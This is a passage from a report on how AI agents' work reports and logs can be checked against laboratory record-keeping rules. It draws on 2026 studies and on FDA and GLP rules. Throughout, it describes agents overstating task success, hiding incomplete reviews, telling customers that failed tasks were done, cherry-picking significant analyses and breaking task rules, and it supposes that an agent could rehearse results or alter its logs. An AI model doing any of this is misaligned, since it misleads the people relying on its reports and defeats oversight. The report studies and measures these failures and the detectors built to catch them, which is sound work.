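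Most notebooks do not have links this detailed. Penkov and Shen examined the documentation and source code of five other platforms and found none that links each number to both its file and the version of the program that extracted it. NOMAD came closest. For each upload, it records the main file, the name of the program that read it, and the version of the whole platform. Penkov and Shen did not test the platforms in use, so they may have missed features in some installations.

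### What outsiders could check in the A-Lab dispute

The dispute over A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, shows why readers need more than a conclusion. Its robots mixed and heated powders, and its software interpreted the results using machine learning rather than a general-purpose agent that calls tools. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

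The evidence was X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks. To identify a powder, the software used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a proposed structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon criticised the analysis on social media, according to Chemistry World (2024). He then joined Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) in repeating the analysis for *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They worked from the graphs in the original paper's supplement, using software that turns a plotted curve back into numbers. The software did not reliably detect the dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed the measurements by adding the plotted fit to the plotted difference between the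 measurements and the fit. They acknowledge that this gave them lower-quality data than the original and that their own fits could be improved.

The available data were enough to test the claims. Leeman and colleagues found at least one fault in 35 of the 36 compounds A-Lab had classed as full successes. In 18 cases, the calculated pattern matched the measured one very poorly. In 24, the A-Lab paper gave no evidence that the metal atoms were arranged in the predicted order, although a known compound with the same atoms mixed at random would explain the pattern. Chemists had already reported three of the compounds. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

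One of the 36 was Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. If the magnesium and nickel atoms were in the predicted order, the published pattern would have an extra peak at about 21.1 degrees, but it doesn't. The structure file published with the paper also has the two metals mixed at random, not in the predicted order. Leeman and colleagues identified the powder as a well-studied mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides. A reader who had only the software's result of "success" could not have found any of this.

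Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the results. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt" that a person could do a better refinement, but he said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

Most recently, in an *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues went back to the diffraction patterns, analysed them by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes. They count the other four as inconclusive and no longer include them in the total. They also write that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The article's title now refers to the synthesis of *inorganic materials* instead of novel ones. Reviewers assessed the new analysis after publication.

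The two sides still disagree. The correction supports most of the software's identifications, while Leeman and colleagues doubted nearly all of them. This may be partly because the two sides asked different questions, since Leeman and colleagues wanted proof that each compound differed from the known ones. But the correction drops much of the original claim that the compounds were new. The team could make the correction only because it still had the diffraction patterns.

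Even with the original data, the four compounds remain inconclusive because X-ray diffraction alone cannot show whether they were present. Different structures can produce nearly identical patterns, so someone would have to test those samples with another technique.

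## How often are agents' reports wrong?

An action log lets a reader check an agent's report, much as the diffraction patterns let Szymanski and colleagues correct the A-Lab paper. In 2026, several research groups tried to measure how often such reports are wrong. Their headline figures range from 17% to 80%, mainly because the groups counted different things.

### What the rules mean by accurate

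In a regulated laboratory, an accurate record must reflect the raw data, justify every deviation and be reviewed by a second person. A correct figure that nobody has compared with the data therefore meets only part of the requirement.

A claim is false if the records contradict it, and unsupported if they do not establish it. In the calibration run, a statement that the agent had fitted all five standards would be false, because the script used four. A statement that someone had prepared the 6 µg/mL standard wrongly might be true, but it would be unsupported, because nothing in the log shows it. An inspector would object to both. The false statement must be removed, but the laboratory could test the standard solution and perhaps confirm the unsupported one.

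### More than a third of coding reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) made the most careful measurement, in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used, and took one report from each. They excluded 33 sessions with no usable report, 16 reports that were out of scope and 16 that were unclear, which left 435 reports.

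One author compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They labelled a claim faithful only if the records supported its full scope, under the conditions it described and for the version of the work it referred to. They labelled it unfaithful if it contradicted the records or clearly went beyond them, so the label covers both false and unsupported claims. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful, and they left claims unresolved when the evidence was missing.

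Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The paper does not give the total number of unfaithful claims, but the results of its automatic checker imply about 484 among 2,356 claims, or one in five. Reports with one or two can account for at most 148 of these, so the other 57 must have averaged about six each. A reviewer who finds one unfaithful claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the rest.

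Sampling error alone gives a range of about 33% to 42%. The true share could be higher, because unresolved claims do not count as unfaithful. The second author checked the first author's labels instead of labelling the reports independently, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

### Mostly claims of success

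To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate sample of clear examples. They started with 1,221 cases of developers objecting to agents' work, which Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had collected for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They kept cases in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. Two authors independently classified the claims, with fairly good agreement (an average kappa of 0.757). They could determine what was wrong with 339 of them.

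The table gives the four categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to more than one category. The laboratory equivalents are invented.

| Category | Claims | Example from a coding session | Laboratory equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", after sending the work to the wrong repository | "Calibration complete", when the procedure requires five standards and the fit used four |
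| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Fourteen to-do items, when the folder contained ten | Six replicates reported, when the analyst ran five |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Blaming one audio component for silence without isolating it | Blaming a pipetting error without testing the solution |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Citing a health check of the old version as proof that the new one works | Citing the previous batch's purity result |

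In the health-check case, an agent sent off a fix for a live service and reported the service as "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it had examined the old version. Later checks found that the old version was still running and the new one had not started. The evidence was real, so a reviewer who asked only whether the health check had passed would have accepted the report.

Another agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for faults, and filtered its output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. The line showed only that Biome had run, and the agent had filtered out the output that could have shown whether it found any faults.

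When agents overstate success, they have often passed a narrower test. In one session, an agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally in the real program, but it hung there on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting the 19-millisecond test and adding that startup in the real program "remains to be checked".

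The sample includes only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted. Users soon find out when a program described as working does not work, but they may never question the agent's explanation of why it failed earlier. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69.3% of all wrong claims.

### What a correction costs

Yang and colleagues followed 286 of these cases from the first wrong report to the last step taken to deal with it. On average, a case took 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times include only the periods when the agent was responding or running tools, not the time the user spent reading, thinking and typing.

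Correcting the sentence was often not enough. After the miscounted to-do list, the user asked how six items had become 14. The agent recounted them and corrected the project's status file, and that correction had to go through the usual process for changes. In the wrong-repository case, the agent had to find the right one and deliver the work again.

Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably with software that still didn't work, and the comparison does not separate it from annoyance at the wrong report. There is no equivalent estimate for errors that nobody noticed, which could do a laboratory more harm if it had already released a batch.

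### What users complain about

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 coding sessions. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass removed those that the conversation did not support. In 22.58% of the remaining 16,118 episodes, the agent had misreported the state of its work, for example by falsely claiming that an upload had succeeded.

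This is a share of the episodes in which something went wrong, not of sessions or reports. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so even if each came from a different session, at most 18% of sessions would contain one. The count omits errors that developers did not notice or fixed without comment.

Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so agents did not necessarily misreport their work more often. The rise in share was also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately.

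Public complaints are a less direct measure of the actual rate. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. Their classifier found 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user did not expect, and these posts contained 6,623 separate complaints. Misrepresentation accounted for 17.3% of the complaints. Most of these, 679 complaints (10.3% of the total), were about agents that misreported their own actions. The rest concerned misrepresentation of the agent's surroundings, tools and sources. In one example of an agent misreporting its own actions, a user found that it had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise.

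Mittal and colleagues warn that Reddit posts do not show how common a failure is, since people tend to post about unusual or frustrating experiences. In their survey of 73 experienced users, how often users had experienced each failure was almost uncorrelated with how often it appeared on Reddit (Spearman correlation 0.03). Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, and they considered misreported actions both serious and hard to notice. If they are right, complaints will undercount misreported actions.

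### Measurements outside programming

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and report how they had done it. Three of the five tasks involved code. The other two were to plan a software team's work from its backlog and to check a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set of files fit in the models' context. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had received at least one line unique to it.

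In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent missed at least one file. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these and did not mention the gap in another 213, so its report was misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. A false claim of complete review is like a laboratory reviewer signing for an audit trail after reading only part of it. Agents that made such claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

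*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what agents told simulated customers with what was in the company's database afterwards. The agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs, and in 616 of those failures (36%) they told the customer they had completed the task, such as issuing a refund. This happened in nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but in 3% of those in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani suggests that independent checking may discourage false claims, but cautions that only one of the three settings had it.

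The measurement closest to laboratory research comes from *Into the Unknown* (2026), in which nine agents each wrote 15 papers on open problems in fields such as materials science and computational chemistry. A language model then audited each paper against the agent's files. It reports that 85 of the 135 papers contained numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 falsely claimed that the agent had completed some of the work. GPT-6 Astra passed every integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents had no paper that passed every check.

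Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. In the calibration run, the equivalent would be reporting the concentration of 4.97 µg/mL with the first fit's R² of 0.967. They also had a different model audit 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many as the original auditor, so the share of papers that fail depends partly on which model does the audit.

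In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results, and one supplied code to reproduce everything in its paper. Seven of 11 respondents had expected the agent to cherry-pick its results.

### Why the figures differ

The table sets out what each group counted. Some of the rates over a wider total are calculated from the published counts.

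| Source | What counted as wrong | Out of | Rate | Rate over a wider total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with any false or unsupported claim | 435 coding reports | 37% | None |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreported work that a developer objected to | 16,118 episodes of trouble | 23% | At most 18% of sessions |
| Mittal and colleagues | Complaints of misrepresentation | 6,623 complaints | 17% | Not meaningful |
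| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews that hid the gap | 774 incomplete reviews | 80% | 55% of all reviews |
| Advani | Failed tasks reported as done | 1,730 failed tasks | 36% | 6% of all tasks |
| *Into the Unknown* | Papers with numbers that contradict the evidence | 135 papers | 63% | None |

Much of the variation comes from differences in the denominator. Smyth and colleagues' 80% and Advani's 36% are shares of cases in which the agent had already fallen short, and both drop sharply when successful work is included. The tests also differ in strictness. Yang and colleagues count a whole report as unfaithful if it contains a single overstated sentence, whereas Advani counts only false claims that the agent finished the job.

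The figures also depend on who looked for errors. Yang and colleagues searched every report in their sample, while Tang and colleagues relied on developers to object. The tasks also differed, and reading dozens of files offers more opportunities for shortcuts than changing one booking. None of the groups studied a regulated laboratory. A laboratory could get a more useful figure by deciding what counts as an error and then checking a random sample of its own agents' reports.

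It is also unclear how agents' error rates compare with people's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite the program statcheck, which recalculated about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. But statcheck compares the numbers in a paper with one another, not with the raw data, and a paper with many p-values is more likely to contain an error. In Penkov and Shen's materials notebook, four of the 17 hand-entered values that could be checked against an instrument file disagreed with it, but that sample is too small to give an error rate for laboratory staff. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same analysis and check both sets of reports against the data.

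### Checking reports against the log

Yang and colleagues also automated the comparison they had made by hand. Their program, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to list the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the records that preceded the report, guided by the four categories of error. It then gives a verdict on each claim, with evidence and reasons. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

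They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports they had labelled. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |
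| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Some of the false alarms are debatable. In one, the agent said that an installation command had created a file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, but the human annotators accepted it because the command normally creates that file. An inspector might have flagged it too.

FaithDetector needs the action log. If a harness kept only the closing message, the program would have nothing to compare it with, and a shortened log could omit the evidence that settles a claim. Like links to the log, FaithDetector cannot reveal what a report leaves out, so it could pass the calibration report. The researchers who defined the categories also labelled the claims used to test it, so the program and the labels may share mistakes. Yang and colleagues recommend it as an aid to a human reviewer, who should check the evidence and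 make the decision.

Advani's results are a reason to be cautious about using language models as checkers. Five models, given the records of customer-service runs, could barely tell false successes from real ones. The best had an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had done the job. FaithDetector may have done better because it uses a newer model and checks one claim at a time. Its task was also easier in one respect, because people wrote its answer key from the same records the checker saw, while Advani's answer key came from the database.

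In Advani's test, a simple classifier based on word patterns caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, compared with 13% for the best model. Half of its flags were false alarms, and it performed worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. A laboratory would need labelled examples of its own reports to use this method.

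Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, monitored the model's internal activity instead of comparing the report with the log. When that activity indicated that a false report was likely, their software prompted the agent to review its work. In tests on three fairly small open models, this reduced false claims of completion by 40.6% on average. A laboratory that uses a commercial model through Claude Code or Codex CLI could not use this method because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

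A program can check some reported numbers without a language model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that simply searching the agent's files for each number accepts 87% to 95% of misattributed numbers, because those numbers are in the files. In the calibration run, such a search would accept both 4.62 and 4.97. The group's own program also tests whether the words around a number point to the right source. Of the 85 hand-labelled claims it certified, 78 (92%) were traceable to the right source.

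However, it certified only about a quarter of the claims it examined. People could trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in the other. A laboratory that treated "not verified" as "false" would therefore reject many correct results, so a person would have to check the remaining three-quarters.

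## Are failed and abandoned attempts recorded?

The agent's calibration report gives a result of 4.97 µg/mL but leaves out a failing result of 4.62 µg/mL. Checking the report's sentences against the log would not reveal the omission. A drug company would have to keep both results and explain why it did not use the failing one.

### Complete data

Section 211.194(a) requires manufacturers to keep complete data, and section 211.192 requires them to "thoroughly" investigate any unexplained discrepancy and any batch that fails a specification, even if they have already distributed the batch (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). They must extend the investigation to other batches that may have the same fault and record their conclusions.

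The FDA expects laboratories to keep records of failed and abandoned attempts, even for very small pieces of work. If someone fills in a form wrongly, the company keeps it with a written reason for replacing it. If an analyst aborts an injection into a chromatography system, the audit trail should capture it and the company should justify it. An analyst who reprocesses a chromatogram keeps every result. If a sound investigation invalidates a result, the quality unit that decides on the batch still receives the original result and the investigation report.

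FDA warning letters have also cited trial runs. Before testing a set of samples, analysts inject a standard solution several times to check that the instrument is working. An analyst who injected the real sample instead could start the official run only if the sample passed, and any failing injections would look like warm-up. The FDA treats this as a violation when the purpose is to disguise testing into compliance. A company that uses an actual sample for the check needs a written procedure and a well-characterised sample from a different batch.

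Researchers outside GxP also keep failures for a statistical reason. If a scientist runs 12 experiments on treatments that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for agents, includes a similar case in which a supervisor tells the agent to report one significant experiment (*p* = 0.031) and suppress the other 11. The common Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0042, so the result is no longer significant. A reader can make that correction only if the record shows all 12 experiments.

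### The Barr ruling

The leading ruling on repeated testing is *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (US District Court for the District of New Jersey, 1993). FDA inspectors had criticised Barr, a drug manufacturer, for not investigating failures or explaining its retests. The government argued that a batch failed if a single result fell outside its specification, while Barr argued that it failed only if further tests confirmed the result.

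Judge Alfred Wolin rejected the government's definition, but he also ruled that an investigation had to begin before any retest and could not consist mainly of retesting. The analyst reports the result to a supervisor, and the two go through the notebook, the calculations, the procedure and the instrument, documenting each step. What they find determines what they may do next:

- If they find a laboratory mistake, such as a wrong calculation, they describe it with evidence, and a limited retest replaces the bad one.
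- If they find nothing, they may retest, but they need more tests to establish whether the first result was an anomaly.
- If the fault lies in manufacturing, the first result is genuine, and more testing cannot improve the batch.

Wolin also ruled that the company's procedure must set an end point for retesting in advance, and that the company must reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory at that point. He set no fixed number of retests, but said that passing three out of four or five out of six would not be enough to overcome a failure, while seven out of eight might be.

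Wolin was wary of averages for a similar reason. In an expert's example, results of 89, 89 and 92 average 90, which is just inside a permitted range of 90 to 110, although two of them failed. He also restricted outlier tests, which are used to justify discarding an odd result on statistical grounds. The United States Pharmacopeia, the official compendium of drug standards, allowed them for biological assays but did not mention chemical assays, which he took as a prohibition on using them there.

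The FDA soon sent its district offices a summary of the ruling and added relevant parts to its guide for inspecting quality control laboratories, according to Pink Sheet's trade news report *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*. Pink Sheet also reported that a later consent order required Barr to send the FDA out-of-specification results for products it reintroduced, unless Barr had clearly documented them as laboratory error. Barr therefore had to report results even when their cause was inconclusive.

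### When the analyst may leave out a standard

The calibration report's three omissions are not equally serious.

Leaving out the 4.62 result is the clearest breach. It came from a test of the batch, so a company that kept only results.csv and the agent's report would not have complete data. Keeping the session file would preserve the result, but the company would still have to investigate it and show it to the quality unit.

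The missing standard matters because it changed the result. If the company's method specifies five standards, fitting four is arguably a modification of the method. Section 211.194(b) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires a record of the reason for any modification, with data showing that the results are at least as accurate as the original method's. Paragraph (c) requires complete records of the testing of standard solutions, so the reading of 0.75 has to stay in the record either way.

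The crash produced no result, and a reader of the report loses little without it. The log should still keep it, as it would an aborted injection, because a reviewer may want to confirm that the script failed from a programming error and not because someone stopped it after seeing an unwelcome number.

The analyst could legitimately leave out the 6 µg/mL standard if an investigation found a cause. On the line through the other four standards, its reading of 0.75 corresponds to (0.75 − 0.010) ÷ 0.0986 = 7.5 µg/mL. If the preparation record showed that a technician drew 7.5 mL of stock solution instead of 6 mL, the analyst would have evidence of the cause and could exclude the standard, ideally after measuring a fresh one. The record would contain both results (4.62 and 4.97 µg/mL), the reason for the exclusion and a second person's review.

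A rule written before the run could also justify the exclusion. For example, the procedure might require leaving out any standard whose concentration, calculated back from the fitted line, is more than 15% away from its known value. The first fit puts the 6 µg/mL standard at 6.98 µg/mL, 16% too high, while the 2, 4 and 8 µg/mL standards are all within 9%. Anyone following that rule would exclude the 6 µg/mL standard whether the sample passed or failed.

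The agent in the example had neither a cause nor a rule for excluding the calibration standard, and it had already seen the failing result. The improvement in R² from 0.967 to 0.9999 does not justify the exclusion, because removing the point farthest from a line usually improves the fit. Without a better reason, the standard stays in the calibration, and the company investigates 4.62 as a failing result.

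### Where failures survive and where they vanish

An agent's action log is usually the best place to look for failures. Researchers can recover a lot from these logs without running new agents. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), for example, scored 119 runs that three benchmarks had already logged. For two of the benchmarks, it compared the agents' verdicts on their experiments with the true results. One is a "speedrun", in which agents try to train a small language model faster than the current record. The other is Chip-Bench, in which they improve a hardware design that a hidden grader scores.

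| Share of experiments | Agent claimed an improvement | Agent saw none | Agent gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun: really beat the run's best so far | 16% | 1% | 3% |
| Speedrun: a later experiment built on it | 91% | 20% | 33% |
| Chip-Bench: really beat the run's best so far | 29% | 20% | 31% |
| Chip-Bench: a later experiment built on it | 52% | 60% | 51% |

In the speedrun, about five in six of the improvements that agents claimed were not real, and agents built on nearly all of them. On Chip-Bench, experiments without a verdict were about as likely to be real improvements as the ones that agents claimed. A laboratory may ask an agent to keep a table of its attempts and mark each as kept or discarded. Such a table is useful, but the agent's labels may be wrong in either direction, so it also needs the measured figure for each attempt, ideally copied by software.

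Apart from deleting files, the easiest way to lose a failed attempt is to leave it out of the work report. Restarting the session can also hide one. If the analyst closes the first session after seeing 4.62 and opens another, the new log contains only the second attempt. If the analyst also copies the instrument readings into a new folder, the old scripts and results will not be there either. The record of the batch would then be incomplete even though each session's log is complete. The FDA's trial-run rule addresses the same practice with injections.

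To address this in paper records, the FDA suggests that a company may issue numbered sets of blank forms and account for every one afterwards. A company could do the same for agent sessions by registering each session that opens a batch's data and requiring the reviewer to account for all of them before release.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined the public record of 24 research systems, most of them built on language models. The developers had released code for 83% of the systems but random seeds or execution traces for only 38%. Outsiders can therefore often inspect a system's code but cannot see which runs its developers or agents abandoned.

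### How agents select what they report

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) tested four agents on simulated data in which every true effect was zero. Each agent could choose its own analysis and was asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analysis fixed in advance would be significant at the 5% level about 5% of the time. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

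An agent can mislead readers by looking at the data, trying several analyses and reporting only one, even if it invents no numbers and does not intend to mislead. The request for a compelling finding also encouraged the agent to search for one. An analyst who asks only for a concentration leaves less room for this, but the agent can still tell from the 4.8 µg/mL limit which answer would be welcome.

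Gunsilius and colleagues also developed a way to detect the selection afterwards. They reset the agent and run it again on random subsets of the data. They then check whether it chooses the same analysis more often on subsets where that analysis gives a *p*-value at least as small as the one it reported. The selection multiplier is

λ = Pr(agent chooses the analysis, given such a small *p*-value) ÷ Pr(agent chooses the analysis).

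The multiplier λ is 1 if the agent's choice of analysis does not depend on the result. By Bayes' rule, when there is no true effect, the probability that a chosen analysis gives a *p*-value at or below the reported *p* is λ times *p*. With a multiplier of 2, a reported value of 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate back to near 5%.

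The agents behaved inconsistently on real data. Given data from a 1994 study of the minimum wage and asked for the most statistically compelling result, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same one every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's assurance that it did not pick its result is therefore weak evidence. Some agents also adjusted their *p*-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not solve the problem, because they had chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data.

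The replay method needs many extra runs, and it works only if the agent accurately describes the analysis it carried out, which agents do not always do. It also covers only the agent's choices. If the analyst rejects three answers and accepts the fourth, replaying the agent from its first prompt will not reproduce that selection.

People and agents can also select results together. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company's staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users. In some sessions, the agent recommended dropping readings from days with unfavourable results. One user asked for "valid reasons we can justify removing this date", much as an analyst might ask about the 6 µg/mL standard. The company now audits completed sessions for exclusions added after the results came in, searches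 across metrics or time windows, and tests extended after someone saw the results. The paper does not report how many sessions had these problems.

Selection also occurs when an agent runs the same experiment many times. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, an October 2026 test by the research institute Epoch AI, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew about it. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared once Epoch AI removed the selection that the task did not allow.

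*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that repeated runs of the same coding agent and model varied widely, and that a disproportionate share of the highest-scoring runs had broken the task's rules. A laboratory that kept only the best run would therefore tend to keep one that had broken the rules, not merely a lucky one, so it would need to audit the runs before ranking them. The gains also shrank by two thirds when the researchers tested on a later year of data than the one the agents had tuned on.

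*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) proposes a direct test for this kind of selection. The system must keep a version-controlled log of every trial. The researchers then swap the final test scores, so that the candidate that did best in training and validation gets the worst score and the one that did worst gets the best. A system that keeps choosing the candidate with the best test score, despite all the other evidence, is selecting on the outcome.

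There is also evidence that agents don't always hide experiments. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on questions from two unpublished papers. They then read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. However, David Africa, who reviewed one of the agents' papers, thought its results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices", according to R&D World. Some collaborators also argued that settling too early on a negative result was a kind of shortcut. Two case studies cannot show which pattern is typical, but the type of request may matter, since these agents were asked to answer a research question and Gunsilius and colleagues' agents were asked to produce a finding.

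### Plans committed before the results

Scientists limit selective reporting by preregistering studies, which means filing the plan before they see the results. They can still report analyses they thought of afterwards, but the paper labels these exploratory so that readers treat them as suggestions, not tests.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, built record-keeping rules into an agent system. Codex CLI, running GPT-6.1-Sol, independently chooses a research question, does the work and writes a paper. Its records are append-only and under version control. It commits each plan before the experiments that use it and lists every claim with its evidence, noting whether the claim is exploratory. One command regenerates the reported numbers from the records. A second agent, Claude Code with a model from a different company, reruns the study, checks that the plans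 came before the results and writes a review.

Fujimura also preregistered his own evaluation and committed to reporting every run he started, without excluding or repeating any after seeing its result. All five runs he reports produced a paper, and two of the five main results were negative or null. One paper states that splitting the data differently reversed its comparisons between methods, a result that a more selective report might have left out.

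In the claims lists, the agents marked 54 of the 83 claims in the five final papers (65%) as exploratory, meaning that they came from work the agents had not planned. Without these labels, a reader could not easily have told them from the other 29.

The reviewer also used the records to catch an agent ignoring its own rule. In run 018, the agent tested whether satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands. It planned to run controls with scrambled data and to qualify the main result if the controls did as well. They did, but the abstract of its first draft presented the improvement without the qualification. The reviewer compared the draft with the plan and flagged this as a critical fault, and the agent rewrote the conclusion to say that it had not established an improvement due to the satellite data. In run 017, the reviewer found that the abstract led with the largest of four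 estimates and left out planned conditions with different results.

The agents accepted all 40 of the reviewer's findings across the five runs, 11 of them only in part. But nobody reviewed the final versions again, and the reviewer reran the agent's own code instead of writing an independent version.

### What a committed plan leaves open

Fujimura's system makes a draft's departures from its plan visible but does not prevent them. In run 018, a reviewer with access to the records had to notice the departure. Fujimura cites the 2025 study of AI scientist systems as showing that post hoc selection is far easier to detect from logs and code than from the finished paper. The external reviewers in his evaluation saw only the papers, so they could not have compared a draft with its plan.

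The agent also writes the plan, so it decides how specific to be. A plan to "fit a calibration line and exclude unsuitable standards" would let the agent drop any standard it chose. The agent then decides which claims to mark as exploratory and which result to put first. Barr's retesting procedure had to specify its end point in advance, and an agent's plan needs the same precision about exclusions, repeat runs and the treatment of crashes. In a regulated laboratory, the company would write these rules, because the agent has no authority to set them.

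People can still change a preregistered plan. After seeing the results of three of his planned runs, Fujimura amended the plan to count an earlier pilot run, so he did not carry out the last planned run. He reports this as a deviation, and readers can judge it because the original plan and the amendment are both on record.

A plan can specify an agent's analysis without specifying which agent will run it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many such open choices in experiments on agents, including switching to a different model version after seeing early results, giving one condition more computing time and running pilots without disclosing them. A laboratory could use the same list for agents that analyse its data. If the plan fixes five standards but not the model, an analyst could run three models and keep only the answer that passed.

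It is also hard to prove that nobody tried the analysis before writing the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration cannot protect analyses that depend on a language model, and proposes preregistering for the next model instead. A researcher cannot rehearse an analysis on a model that does not exist yet. Waiting for the next model would be impractical for a laboratory, but the risk is the same. An agent could calculate 4.62 in its scratchpad, write a plan that excludes the 6 µg/mL standard, commit it and then run the official analysis. Git would show the plan before the result, and only the action log from before the commit would show the trial. If the trial took place in an earlier session, the reviewer would need that session's file too.

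## Can earlier entries be erased or overwritten?

A session file can reveal a rehearsed analysis only if nobody has changed it. The analyst can edit it in any text editor, and the agent could change it too, unless the harness blocks the command. A text file has no binding or page numbers to show that an entry is missing.

### The correction rule

The GLP rule in FindLaw requires corrections to both handwritten and automated entries to leave the original readable and to show the reason, the date and the person responsible. The rule for electronic records, section 11.10(e) in the eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, states that changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information" but does not require a reason. A system that stores the old value, the new value, the user and the time could therefore satisfy section 11.10(e), while a GLP laboratory would also need a field for the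 reason. An audit trail that drops overwritten numbers, as the one in Penkov and Shen's notebook does, would fall short of both rules.

Section 11.10(e) also requires audit trails to record operators' actions "independently". An agent's work report could not serve as the audit trail, because the agent would be recording its own changes. The harness's log is a better candidate.

The rules protect entries but not drafts. A chemist may think of three ways to word an observation before writing one down, and an agent may rewrite a script several times before running it. But once a script has produced a result, the laboratory needs the version that ran. In the calibration run, it therefore needs both the first script and the third.

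### What an agent's ordinary tools do

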